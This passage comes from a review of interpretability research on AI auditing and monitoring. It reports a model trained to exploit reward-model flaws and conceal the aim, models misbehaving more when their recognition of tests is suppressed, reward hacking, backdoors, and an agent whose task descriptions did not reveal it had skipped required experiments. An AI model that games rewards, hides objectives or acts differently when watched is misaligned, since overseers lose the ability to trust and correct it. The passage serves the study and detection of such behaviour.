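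The problem becomes manageable if most connections hardly matter. If each neuron had 100 important inputs, there would be about 46 million connections, and describing them would cost about $2.1 million. Some evidence suggests that most connections do hardly matter. ACDC kept only 0.2 per cent of edges in the task about years, and Arora and colleagues used about 100 neurons to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. Researchers can also prune most of the nodes in an attribution graph and keep most of the behaviour it explains.

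All of this evidence comes from single tasks or prompts, and a model could use different connections for each. If every behaviour needed 68 edges and no two shared any, about 470 behaviours would use all 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. It would take more behaviours if they shared edges, and Merullo and colleagues found that two quite different tasks had most of their important heads in common. But ACDC's edges are also coarse. A single edge between two MLP layers in GPT-2 small covers 9.4 million pairs of neurons, and ACDC's result doesn't show how many of those pairs matter.

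Researchers also need a way to identify important connections without much computation. The direct weight between every pair of neurons is quick to calculate, but Ameisen and colleagues found that many strongly connected features are never active together. Attribution patching avoids this problem by using real prompts, but it estimates the effect of changing one component at a time. Zhang and Wang point out that the number of calculations needed to measure how components interact grows with the square of the number of components. A one-at-a-time search can also miss backup heads. Sparse connections could therefore make it practical to catalogue a model's ordinary behaviour well before a complete catalogue is possible.

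### Explaining whole circuits

An agent is an AI model that can use tools, run code and decide what to do next. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents circuits that a program or a person had already located and asked them what each component did. Their system, HYVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and writes code to test it by intervening on the model. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the system tries again, up to three times.

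The researchers used 84 small transformers built to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting, so that they would know the right answers. The circuits averaged about two components. They then tried a harder case, a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers.

| AI model running HYVE | Correct role labels | Correct account of the task | Code that ran without errors | Correct descriptions in Llama-3-8B |
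|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | Not tested |

The role labels are less impressive than they look, because there were only five to choose from and always answering "mapper", the most common one, would have been right 44 per cent of the time. Success on the small transformers was also a poor predictor of success on the real model, Llama. Gemini gave the best accounts of the artificial tasks but got only one component right in Llama, mainly because it mistook signals that merely accompanied the answer for causes of it.

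The agents' hypotheses usually fitted their observations, and most failures came in testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests were often incomplete. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HYVE's fixed procedure. It described the tasks just as accurately but the components less well. Its task descriptions alone would not have revealed that it intervened on the model in only 15 cases and, in four others, guessed from the examples without loading the model.

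#### Comparing agents with published explanations

Real circuits have no known correct explanation to check against, so *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) compared an agent's explanations of six circuits with those that researchers had published. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, often agreed with the researchers. But an AI model that read a fixed set of results in one pass did about as well, even though the agent designed its own experiments and used tools about 14 times per component.

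Some of this agreement could have come from memory. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads and their roles. They then added increasing amounts of random noise to the experimental results. Accuracy barely changed until noise made up more than about 70 per cent of the mix, then fell substantially. The agent was therefore using the data, but the test doesn't show how much it also relied on memory.

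The published answers used to grade agents can be wrong too, so an agent could lose marks for correctly rejecting one. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases.

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a test that needs no human explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They used the effect of each swap as a distance between heads and scored how well each grouping put similar heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Expert groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random ones averaged between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent found some real structure, but usually less than the experts. The test doesn't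 assess the descriptions, so a perfectly sorted group of heads could still have the wrong label.

### Agents that run their own investigations

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom. Each agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and had to find the feature that best represented it among the 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. The agents wrote their own test passages, compared candidates and decided when to stop. The researchers ran ten agents on 20 concepts and compared the agents' choices with features that experts had selected.

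The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for the experts. Agents were good at finding features that respond to the right text. Kimi scored 92.9 on this, which means roughly that its features responded more strongly to a passage about the concept than to a control passage 96 per cent of the time. The experts' features did so more than 99 per cent of the time.

The gap was much wider when the researchers used the features to steer the model's writing towards the concept. On a four-point scale of relevance, the features chosen by Grok 4.6, the best agent at steering, added about 1.3 points, and the experts' features added about 2.3. Part of this gap may exist because some of the experts' features came from public collections made for steering. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often designed sensible comparisons and then misread the results. Scores rose with the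 agents' general ability, so newer models would probably do better.

Finding a named concept is still easier than finding a problem nobody has named. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an agent that investigated 56 language models, each with a hidden behaviour that researchers had planted, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. Tools that examined a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used only the model's outputs. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to those that arise naturally.

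### How automation can multiply errors

One explainer model can make the same mistake about every neuron, whereas mistakes vary from person to person. Barez and colleagues warn that the model's errors spread through the whole catalogue. Averaging over more neurons doesn't remove these shared errors. For example, Choi and colleagues based all their descriptions on the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, so their catalogue contains little information about weaker activations.

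Choosing the highest-scoring description can also favour wording that suits the simulator but means little to people. Choi and colleagues had trained their simulator on descriptions much like the ones it later scored. When they used a different simulator without this training, the average score fell from 0.61 to 0.38, so the score depends on the simulator as well as the description. Much of the fall may be because the second simulator was worse at the task, and the automated descriptions still scored higher than the human ones (0.38 against 0.34).

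Agents can also try many explanations and report only the one that worked. Suppose a wrong explanation has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If an agent tries 25 independent wrong explanations, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72 per cent

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examines this risk in systems that carry out whole machine-learning projects, by requiring them to log every trial. The scientific literature can make the problem worse. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that AI systems learn from a record that overrepresents positive results, and that they can't look up unpublished failed experiments. An agent that has read about dozens of successful circuit analyses and few failed ones may expect to find a neat circuit everywhere.

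Human checking then becomes the slowest step, and it can become less careful because people tend to trust long, confidently worded automated reports. Programs may be able to help with the checking too. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that checks interpretability research by reading the write-up and running the code. In 30 pieces of research by people and AI agents, it found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed.

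### Would the proposed safeguards catch these errors?

Barez and colleagues propose five layers of protection.

| Safeguard | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Human sampling | Experts check a random share of explanations, such as 5 per cent, without knowing which ones have already passed or failed other checks |
| Consistency and causal checks | The system repeats its explanations with different settings and AI models, and tests some by intervening on the network |
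| Adversarial tests | Auditors build misleading components to see whether they fool the system |
| Error estimates | The system states its confidence, and auditors measure its errors on components with known explanations |
| Rules for use | Regulators treat untested explanations as hypotheses and require new checks when the model or the system changes |

Repeating an explanation with another AI model should expose random mistakes, but it is less likely to expose shared ones, because two explainers given the same strongly activating passages can miss the same weaker activations. The causal checks are more promising, since a description that scores well only because it suits the simulator is unlikely to predict what happens when researchers patch the neuron. But someone has to confirm that the checks took place, because Claude Code skipped interventions in about half of its cases and still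 described the tasks as accurately as HYVE did.

Tests with known answers work only if the agent hasn't memorised the answers and the test cases resemble the real model. Haklay and colleagues' work suggests that agents may have memorised famous circuits, and Gemini's results in Llama suggest that artificial circuits may not resemble those in real models. Auditors could avoid both problems by planting new mechanisms in realistic models, although natural mechanisms may still be harder to find than planted ones.

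None of the five layers explicitly requires a record of every failed attempt, which is the most direct protection against selective reporting. The rules on reproducibility come closest, but an agent could satisfy them by reproducing its one success without reporting its failures. A complete log would let auditors see that an explanation passed on the 25th try and demand a test on new data. Khan and colleagues also recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers.

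Sampling works well for common errors. Experts checking 1,000 random descriptions at 3.6 minutes each would need about 60 hours, and could estimate an error rate of 10 per cent to within about two percentage points. Checking the suggested 5 per cent of Llama's 917,504 descriptions would take one person about 16 months. If only ten descriptions in the catalogue were dangerously wrong, this larger sample would still miss all ten about 60 per cent of the time.

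Barez and colleagues also suggest that people look closely at components whose descriptions mention something relevant to safety. This makes good use of their time when the descriptions are right. But if the explainer mislabelled a neuron involved in deception as a punctuation detector, people following this rule would have no reason to look at it.

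## What has partial understanding been good for so far?

One way to judge an incomplete explanation is by whether it helps people do something better than they could with simpler methods, such as reading a model's outputs, searching its training data or training a small classifier. By that standard, partial understanding has been most useful for finding leads and explaining single incidents that researchers could then investigate in other ways. Activations are also useful for detecting patterns researchers already know about, but simple classifiers that ignore individual components usually detect them at least as well as methods that use those components.

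### An audit with a known answer

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test in which Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The objective concerned reward models, which are AI models that score a chatbot's answers during training by imitating human ratings.

The researchers invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude on documents that presented these flaws as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models rather than 47 separate habits. They also trained it never to admit why it behaved this way.

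Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model, and failed. The comparison doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the few documents that described the flaws.

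The best-performing team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave Claude a sentence about an AI model with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the sparse autoencoder features that became active, and found one that responded to documents about flaws in reward models. A search tool that ranks training documents by similarity of meaning found the crucial documents just as well when the researchers typed in the same sentence. This weakened their initial impression that the features offered a way to extract knowledge the model was concealing.

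The features did better when the researchers started from the odd behaviour itself. If Claude puts chocolate in an omelette, searching the training data for similar text turns up more recipes but not the cause. But some of the features active while Claude wrote the recipe were for reward-model flaws. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that the features helped cause Claude to add the chocolate.

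The teams also learned a lot without looking inside the model. Claude rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors began its reply with what looked like a private note, it sometimes went on to remind itself not to mention reward models. When the researchers had it write both sides of a conversation, the questions it wrote for the user sometimes revealed the secret. These methods require few resources, and in AuditBench, a later test with 56 models, an automated auditor did best with tools of this kind.

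### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

Auditors also need to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. During Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model often said that it suspected one. Researchers took the difference between its activations on text that suggested a test and on text that did not, and used that difference as a steering vector, v. They subtracted it from the residual stream while the model ran:

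h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. Claude then mentioned its suspicions less often, and in some tests it misbehaved somewhat more often.

This is probably the clearest case of partial understanding answering an important question. Transcripts can show that a model mentioned a test and behaved well, but not whether it would have behaved differently if it had not suspected one. The researchers could investigate that without knowing how Claude recognises a test or how recognition changes its decisions.

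Not knowing the mechanism limits what the experiment can show. A vector made this way contains everything that differs between the two sets of text. If the test prompts were also more dramatic, for example, subtracting v would make the model respond less to drama as well. Any large disturbance can also change a model's behaviour, so the experiment shows little without a comparison with unrelated vectors. And if Claude recognises some tests by a different route, subtracting v might not affect that route.

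### Detecting harmful requests

Detecting a known pattern requires even less understanding. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to labelled examples of, say, harmful and harmless requests:

probability of harm = σ(w · x + c)

Here x is the model's activation, w is a list of weights, c is a constant and σ converts any number into a probability. Nobody has to know what the parts of x represent.

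In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that detectors of harmful intent worked worse when they used sparse autoencoder features than when they used raw activations. Features could plausibly have helped, since a detector based on a few meaningful features might rely less on accidents of its training examples and so work better on unfamiliar prompts. But linear probes on raw activations performed very well, including on kinds of prompt that were not in their training data. Autoencoders specialised for chat closed only about half of the gap.

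Features can still help people see what a detector has learned. When researchers at Anthropic compared classifiers built on features with classifiers built on raw activations in 2024, the feature-based ones did best on synthetic test data, while raw activations did slightly better on a human dataset. The features also exposed a flaw in the synthetic training data. One classifier treated instructions about academic formatting, such as putting headings in italics, as a sign that a request was harmless. Someone might have got past it by asking for dangerous information in the form of a paper. The accuracy score alone would not have shown this unless the test data happened to include such requests.

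Probes can also detect hidden behaviours. Anthropic tested them on models with a backdoor, a trained-in bad behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The researchers built the probes from simple yes-or-no questions, without any examples of the trigger. The probes had an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that set off the behaviour would score higher than a randomly chosen one that did not more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers applied the probes only at the last token of the prompt, so they could flag the behaviour before the model had written anything.

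Detecting a behaviour is easier than controlling it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried in November 2026 to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering along a direction built from the same six questions. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone worried about an unknown backdoor would not have the trigger. The two results don't conflict, because these models were different from Anthropic's, but together they show why a good detector is weak evidence that researchers have found the mechanism behind a behaviour.

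Companies have begun to apply the same idea to everyday problems. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a model shows a clear internal signal when it games the way a task is graded, and that probes can detect this signal in real time. An independent comparison with monitors that read only the model's outputs would show how much the probes add.

### Neurons as ready-made detectors

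Probes need labelled examples, which may not exist for a new kind of misuse. In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap asked whether a model's own neurons could be used instead in such cases. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons based on the passages that activated them most strongly, automated descriptions of the neurons, and the words they promoted. This selection required no labels or additional training.

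The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful when someone can describe what to look for but has few labelled examples. Their output vectors also steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

Comparing finetuned models with the originals neuron by neuron also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This requires a copy of the model from before finetuning, which a developer will usually have but an outsider may not.

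The researchers also examined unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose hazardous knowledge. They used public models that had supposedly unlearned facts useful for cyberattacks. A lower score on questions about those facts doesn't show whether the facts are gone or something now stops the model from using them, and someone might be able to undo such a block. Most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge through mechanisms resembling backdoors, and studying the neurons helped the researchers see how.

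### The Jacobian lens

Two tools from 2026 express an activation in words without first dividing the model into neurons, features or circuits. Researchers using them also don't have to decide in advance which concept to look for.

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read the output vectors of single neurons, though Gurnee and colleagues designed it for the whole residual stream. The lens averages the Jacobian, which measures the effect of a small change, over many positions in 1,000 prompts, and it counts effects on later tokens as well as on the current one. A calculation on a single prompt would mix the model's general readiness to output a word with its use of the concept at that point in the prompt. Averaging is meant to isolate the general readiness.

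The lens outputs a ranked list of words, many of which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it produced "halfway" and "done" while the model was counting to five. It produced "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. During safety tests, the lens sometimes produced "fake" or "fictional". When the researchers removed the representations of these words, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had not otherwise shown, much as in the Sonnet 4.5 steering experiment.

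The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. Its average also includes positions where the calculation is very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced this noise by sorting activations into clusters, calculating a separate J for each and combining them with learned weights. The weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, the new version more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

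The lens may be unable to read some of the model's processing. *J-Space*, a commentary on the work, describes an experiment in which researchers altered the representation of Spanish that the lens had found. Claude then answered a question that depended on a passage's language with "Victor Hugo", a French author, but still continued the same passage in good Spanish. The model seems to use one representation of the language to answer questions and another to write. A researcher who saw only the first result might have concluded that the edit had removed all the model's information about the passage's language. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, predicts that the lens will be useful but limited in practice, mainly for generating hypotheses during audits.

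### Natural language autoencoders

The other tool produces whole sentences. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call them the verbalizer, V, which turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor, R, which tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Training minimises

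loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

A description is good by this measure if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. The finished versions explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

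The verbalizer's initial training is another source of error, and it is harder to rule out. Before the main training, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" while reading a text, then trained the verbalizer to imitate the resulting summaries. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. A description may sound like a train of thought partly because the verbalizer learned to imitate those summaries.

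The descriptions also contain many false details. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Such errors were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning. Broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for claims about the model's reasoning, where these patterns may not hold.

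The researchers tested whether a description reflects something the model uses by editing it and turning the edit into a steering vector. In their example, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit". They changed the references to rabbits, carrots and habits in the description to mice, cheese and houses, ran both versions through R, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the steering was strong enough, Claude stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the verses made little sense.

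### Recognising a test without saying so

Developers often monitor models by reading their written reasoning, but Lindsey notes that recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used the descriptions to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the model as aware of a test if another AI model judged that any of the 50 descriptions referred to one. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, by this measure, Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

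Nobody can directly observe whether the model recognised a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards recognising tests and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. On seven of the 16 tests, it exceeded 5 per cent even though the model never mentioned a test in writing.

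The percentages themselves mean less than the comparisons. If the judge wrongly flagged just one description in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm among 50 independent descriptions would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

The researchers found two false alarms in 50 Claude Code sessions, a rate of 4 per cent. With so few sessions, the true rate could be from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. The measure can also miss obvious cases. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, it detected recognition less often than reading what the model wrote did, because the 50 tokens usually missed the short passage where Claude mentioned its suspicion.

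### The audit again, without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had an AI agent audit the model from the 2025 auditing game. Earlier agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents about reward-model flaws, but failed with one trained without them. Real auditors may not have such documents, so the researchers trained both tools only on general text.

Agents without access to the target's training data identified the hidden motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when they had the natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3 per cent when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got Claude to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions that linked the choice to known flaws in reward models.

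This is better evidence that looking inside a model helps than the original game was, because the agents could not simply have found the documents. The success rate is still low, at 12 per cent. If attempts were independent, ten of them would include at least one success about 72 per cent of the time, but the auditor would also receive eight or nine wrong reports and would need a way to pick out the right one.

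The researchers also had evidence about which layer to read, which a real auditor might lack. Earlier work had found a feature for reward-model flaws just before the middle of the model, and they read activations from there. Autoencoders trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual flaws but not the idea that connected them. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained some knowledge of the fictional documents. Some of its answer could therefore have come from that knowledge and not from the activation it was describing. That would still help an auditor, but it would be weaker evidence of what the target model was using at that moment.

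When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, many searched for "reward model" and found the answer almost immediately. The autoencoder gave them no advantage. It did help agents who had all the training data, partly because those agents tended to search the later stages, which did not contain the answer.

### Explaining a single incident

Natural language autoencoders have been more convincing when researchers used them to investigate a known problem. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The same pattern appeared in four other conversations, with Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

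This suggested that the model was guessing the user's native language from slight cues. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. These probably explained where the behaviour came from, even though the researchers had not traced the circuit that produced it, and the evidence no longer depended on the descriptions being accurate.

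In another incident, Claude ran code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, using a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result, rather than planning to deceive the user. They referred to deception only at the token where Claude gave the answer. An attribution graph supported this account by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while Claude read the problem.

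The method's heavy use of computation matters less in such cases. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million. That is too much for routine monitoring, but researchers investigating one incident can concentrate on a few passages. They can also tolerate false details, because a wrong lead wastes only the time needed to check it. A monitor that judges millions of conversations needs a known error rate, and a probe fitted to labelled examples usually works better for that purpose.

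## Where does partial understanding fail?

Partial understanding is riskiest when it is used to claim that a model lacks something, such as a hidden goal. An investigator who overlooks the one mechanism that produces such a goal will wrongly conclude that the model doesn't have it, while one who follows a false lead about a single incident loses only a little time. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees may fail unexpectedly if they rest on incomplete understanding. The risk also affects any conclusion that depends on many descriptions at once or on text unlike the text researchers studied.

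### Why absence claims are the hardest case

To show that a model has no hidden goal, researchers have to rule out every component, and every combination of components, that could produce one. Random checks can't provide this kind of assurance. If a share u of a model's components defied explanation, the chance of understanding 300 random ones in a row would be (1 − u)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence:

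u = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1 per cent

In a model with 10 million components, up to 100,000 could still be unexplained after 300 successes, and a hidden mechanism might need only 20 of them.

Larger samples reduce the uncertainty slowly. If researchers checked 30,000 of a model's 10 million components and understood them all, up to about 1,000 of the rest could still be unexplained. If only one component were dangerous, they would have to check 9.5 million to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. A human expert took 3.6 minutes to describe a neuron in Llama. At that rate, checking 9.5 million components would take one person about 285 years of full-time work.

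A targeted search is more efficient, but an unsuccessful one is only as informative as the search is sensitive. Let p be the probability of a hidden mechanism before the search, and s the probability that the search would find it if it existed. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + 1 − p]

In the repeat of Anthropic's auditing game, AI agents without the training data identified the hidden motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. If the probability that a model contains a hidden mechanism is 10 per cent, and an attempt has a 12 per cent chance of finding it when it exists, one failed attempt lowers that probability only to 8.9 per cent. Ten failed attempts would lower it to about 3 per cent if they were independent, but attempts with the same tool probably miss the same things. For a single failed search to lower it to 0.1 per cent, the search would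 have to find such mechanisms more than 99 per cent of the time.

### When a conclusion depends on many descriptions

Errors that seem rare in a catalogue can be common in explanations built from it. If each description is right 95 per cent of the time and a behaviour runs through 20 components, the chance that all 20 descriptions are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 per cent

Nearly two thirds of such explanations would therefore contain at least one mistake, although a mistake about a backup component might hardly matter.

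This calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely for every component. If errors cluster, 36 per cent is too low for most behaviours. For example, an explainer model might describe components that track nested brackets badly and all others well. Explanations of programming behaviour would then contain many errors, and most other explanations would contain none. In the extreme case, where the descriptions in each explanation are either all right or all wrong, 95 per cent of explanations would be correct.

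The figure can also be too optimistic. If every group of 20 components contained exactly one error, no explanation would be entirely right. More realistically, the components behind a rare behaviour may be harder to describe than average. If their descriptions were right only 80 per cent of the time, the chance that all 20 were right would be about 1 per cent.

### Descriptions that hold for only one kind of text

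Researchers often describe a component by looking for a pattern in the text that activates it most strongly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that a convincing pattern in one collection of text could disappear in another. In questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

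The researchers took the ten sentences in a dataset that most strongly activated each neuron and had two annotators look for a pattern. The controls were sentences that scored highly along random directions in BERT's activations, and sentences chosen at random. The annotators didn't know whether a set was a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of the random samples. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

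The random directions suggest an explanation. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences that score highest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so a different group of similar sentences scores highest in each dataset. Some of the patterns may have been imaginary, since one annotator found nearly three times as many per direction as another.

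Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9 per cent in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some neurons did have a consistent meaning across datasets, although the top ten activating sentences were a poor guide to it.

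These "neurons" were entries in BERT's final output for each sentence, which are more like entries in the residual stream than hidden units in an MLP. The study therefore doesn't refute the recent findings about MLP neurons. It does show that a pattern can look convincing when researchers examine only one kind of text, so they should test a description on several kinds.

In November 2026, testingthewaters raised a similar concern about Goodfire's work on neurons. Interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations, so the prompts used to test it matter a great deal. The post proposes testing the descriptions on several kinds of unusual input:

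- random patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt
- gibberish
- "glitch" tokens and other sequences that provoke strange behaviour
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks and malicious prompts

It also suggests a simple standard, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

A very large corpus doesn't remove this problem. Goodfire compared its artificial examples with a corpus of 10 billion tokens, but a phrase that occurs on average once in 100 billion tokens would have about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in it. The phrase's rarity in ordinary text gives no protection, because someone who knows it can type it. Goodfire's descriptions may be accurate on unusual inputs too, but researchers can only find out by testing them on such inputs.

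### Small effects that matter in rare cases

Researchers often ignore weak activations because removing them hardly changes a model's average loss. But the average rise of 0.058 nats in Goodfire's test could have come equally from every token or entirely from a small share of them. If it came from only one token in 100, the model would give the correct token about 330 times less probability at those positions. Researchers should therefore report the worst errors as well as the average, and measure them on unusual prompts too.

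Many weak activations can together have a large effect. Suppose a neuron fires only when its input exceeds 1, and 200 earlier neurons each contribute between −0.01 and 0.01. On ordinary text, these contributions mostly cancel and the total stays close to zero. If an unusual prompt made every contribution 0.01, the total would be 2 and the neuron would fire. A description that covered only strong activations would leave out all 200 neurons responsible.

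The error left by a sparse autoencoder poses the same problem, because a low average gives little reassurance about the one prompt that matters.

### How patching can mislead

Causal experiments can reveal when a description is wrong, but they have their own blind spots. Patching a whole component can make it seem unimportant because a backup takes over. Patching a single direction within a component can do the opposite and make an unused direction seem important, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated with a tiny network. It takes a number x and calculates three hidden values and an output:

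h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output ignores h₁. It would respond to h₂, but h₂ is always zero, so only h₃ carries x to the output.

If x is 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. If x is 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. Suppose a researcher patches the second run into the first along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, so the patch adds 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

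The patch activates a dormant pathway using information that normally doesn't affect the output. This makes the patch appear to show where the network stores x, although the network uses neither h₁ nor h₂ to produce its output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the circuit GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects. They took an MLP layer that earlier researchers had found to contribute little and patched it with activations from sentences that gave the two names in the opposite order. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name. But patching only one direction in the layer, found by optimising for an effect on the output, reduced that preference by 46.7 per cent.

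They then removed the part of this direction that the layer's output matrix ignores. If the direction carried the information, this should have made no difference, but the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream passed a similar test. It reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent before the test, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5 per cent afterwards.

The layer leaves plenty of room for such illusions. It has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. The researchers expect to find illusory directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components. They also think dormant pathways explain why other researchers could edit a fact by changing weights that did not seem to store it.

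In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion is so broad that it includes intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, because a different choice of coordinates would make the "illusory" direction the real one. They argue that in a real model, this change of coordinates would require mixing activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

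Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, the result suggests that deleting a direction the model doesn't normally use may do nothing to remove a behaviour. Dormant pathways also matter for claims that something is absent from a model, because they could change the output even though ordinary inputs don't activate them. The experiments show that patches can activate these pathways, but not whether any text could.

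### Nanda's case for imperfect evidence

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei hoped that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks. A common argument for such optimism is that a deceptive AI can say whatever its developers want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda writes that he once accepted this argument but now thinks people who make it are judging behavioural tests by a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either.

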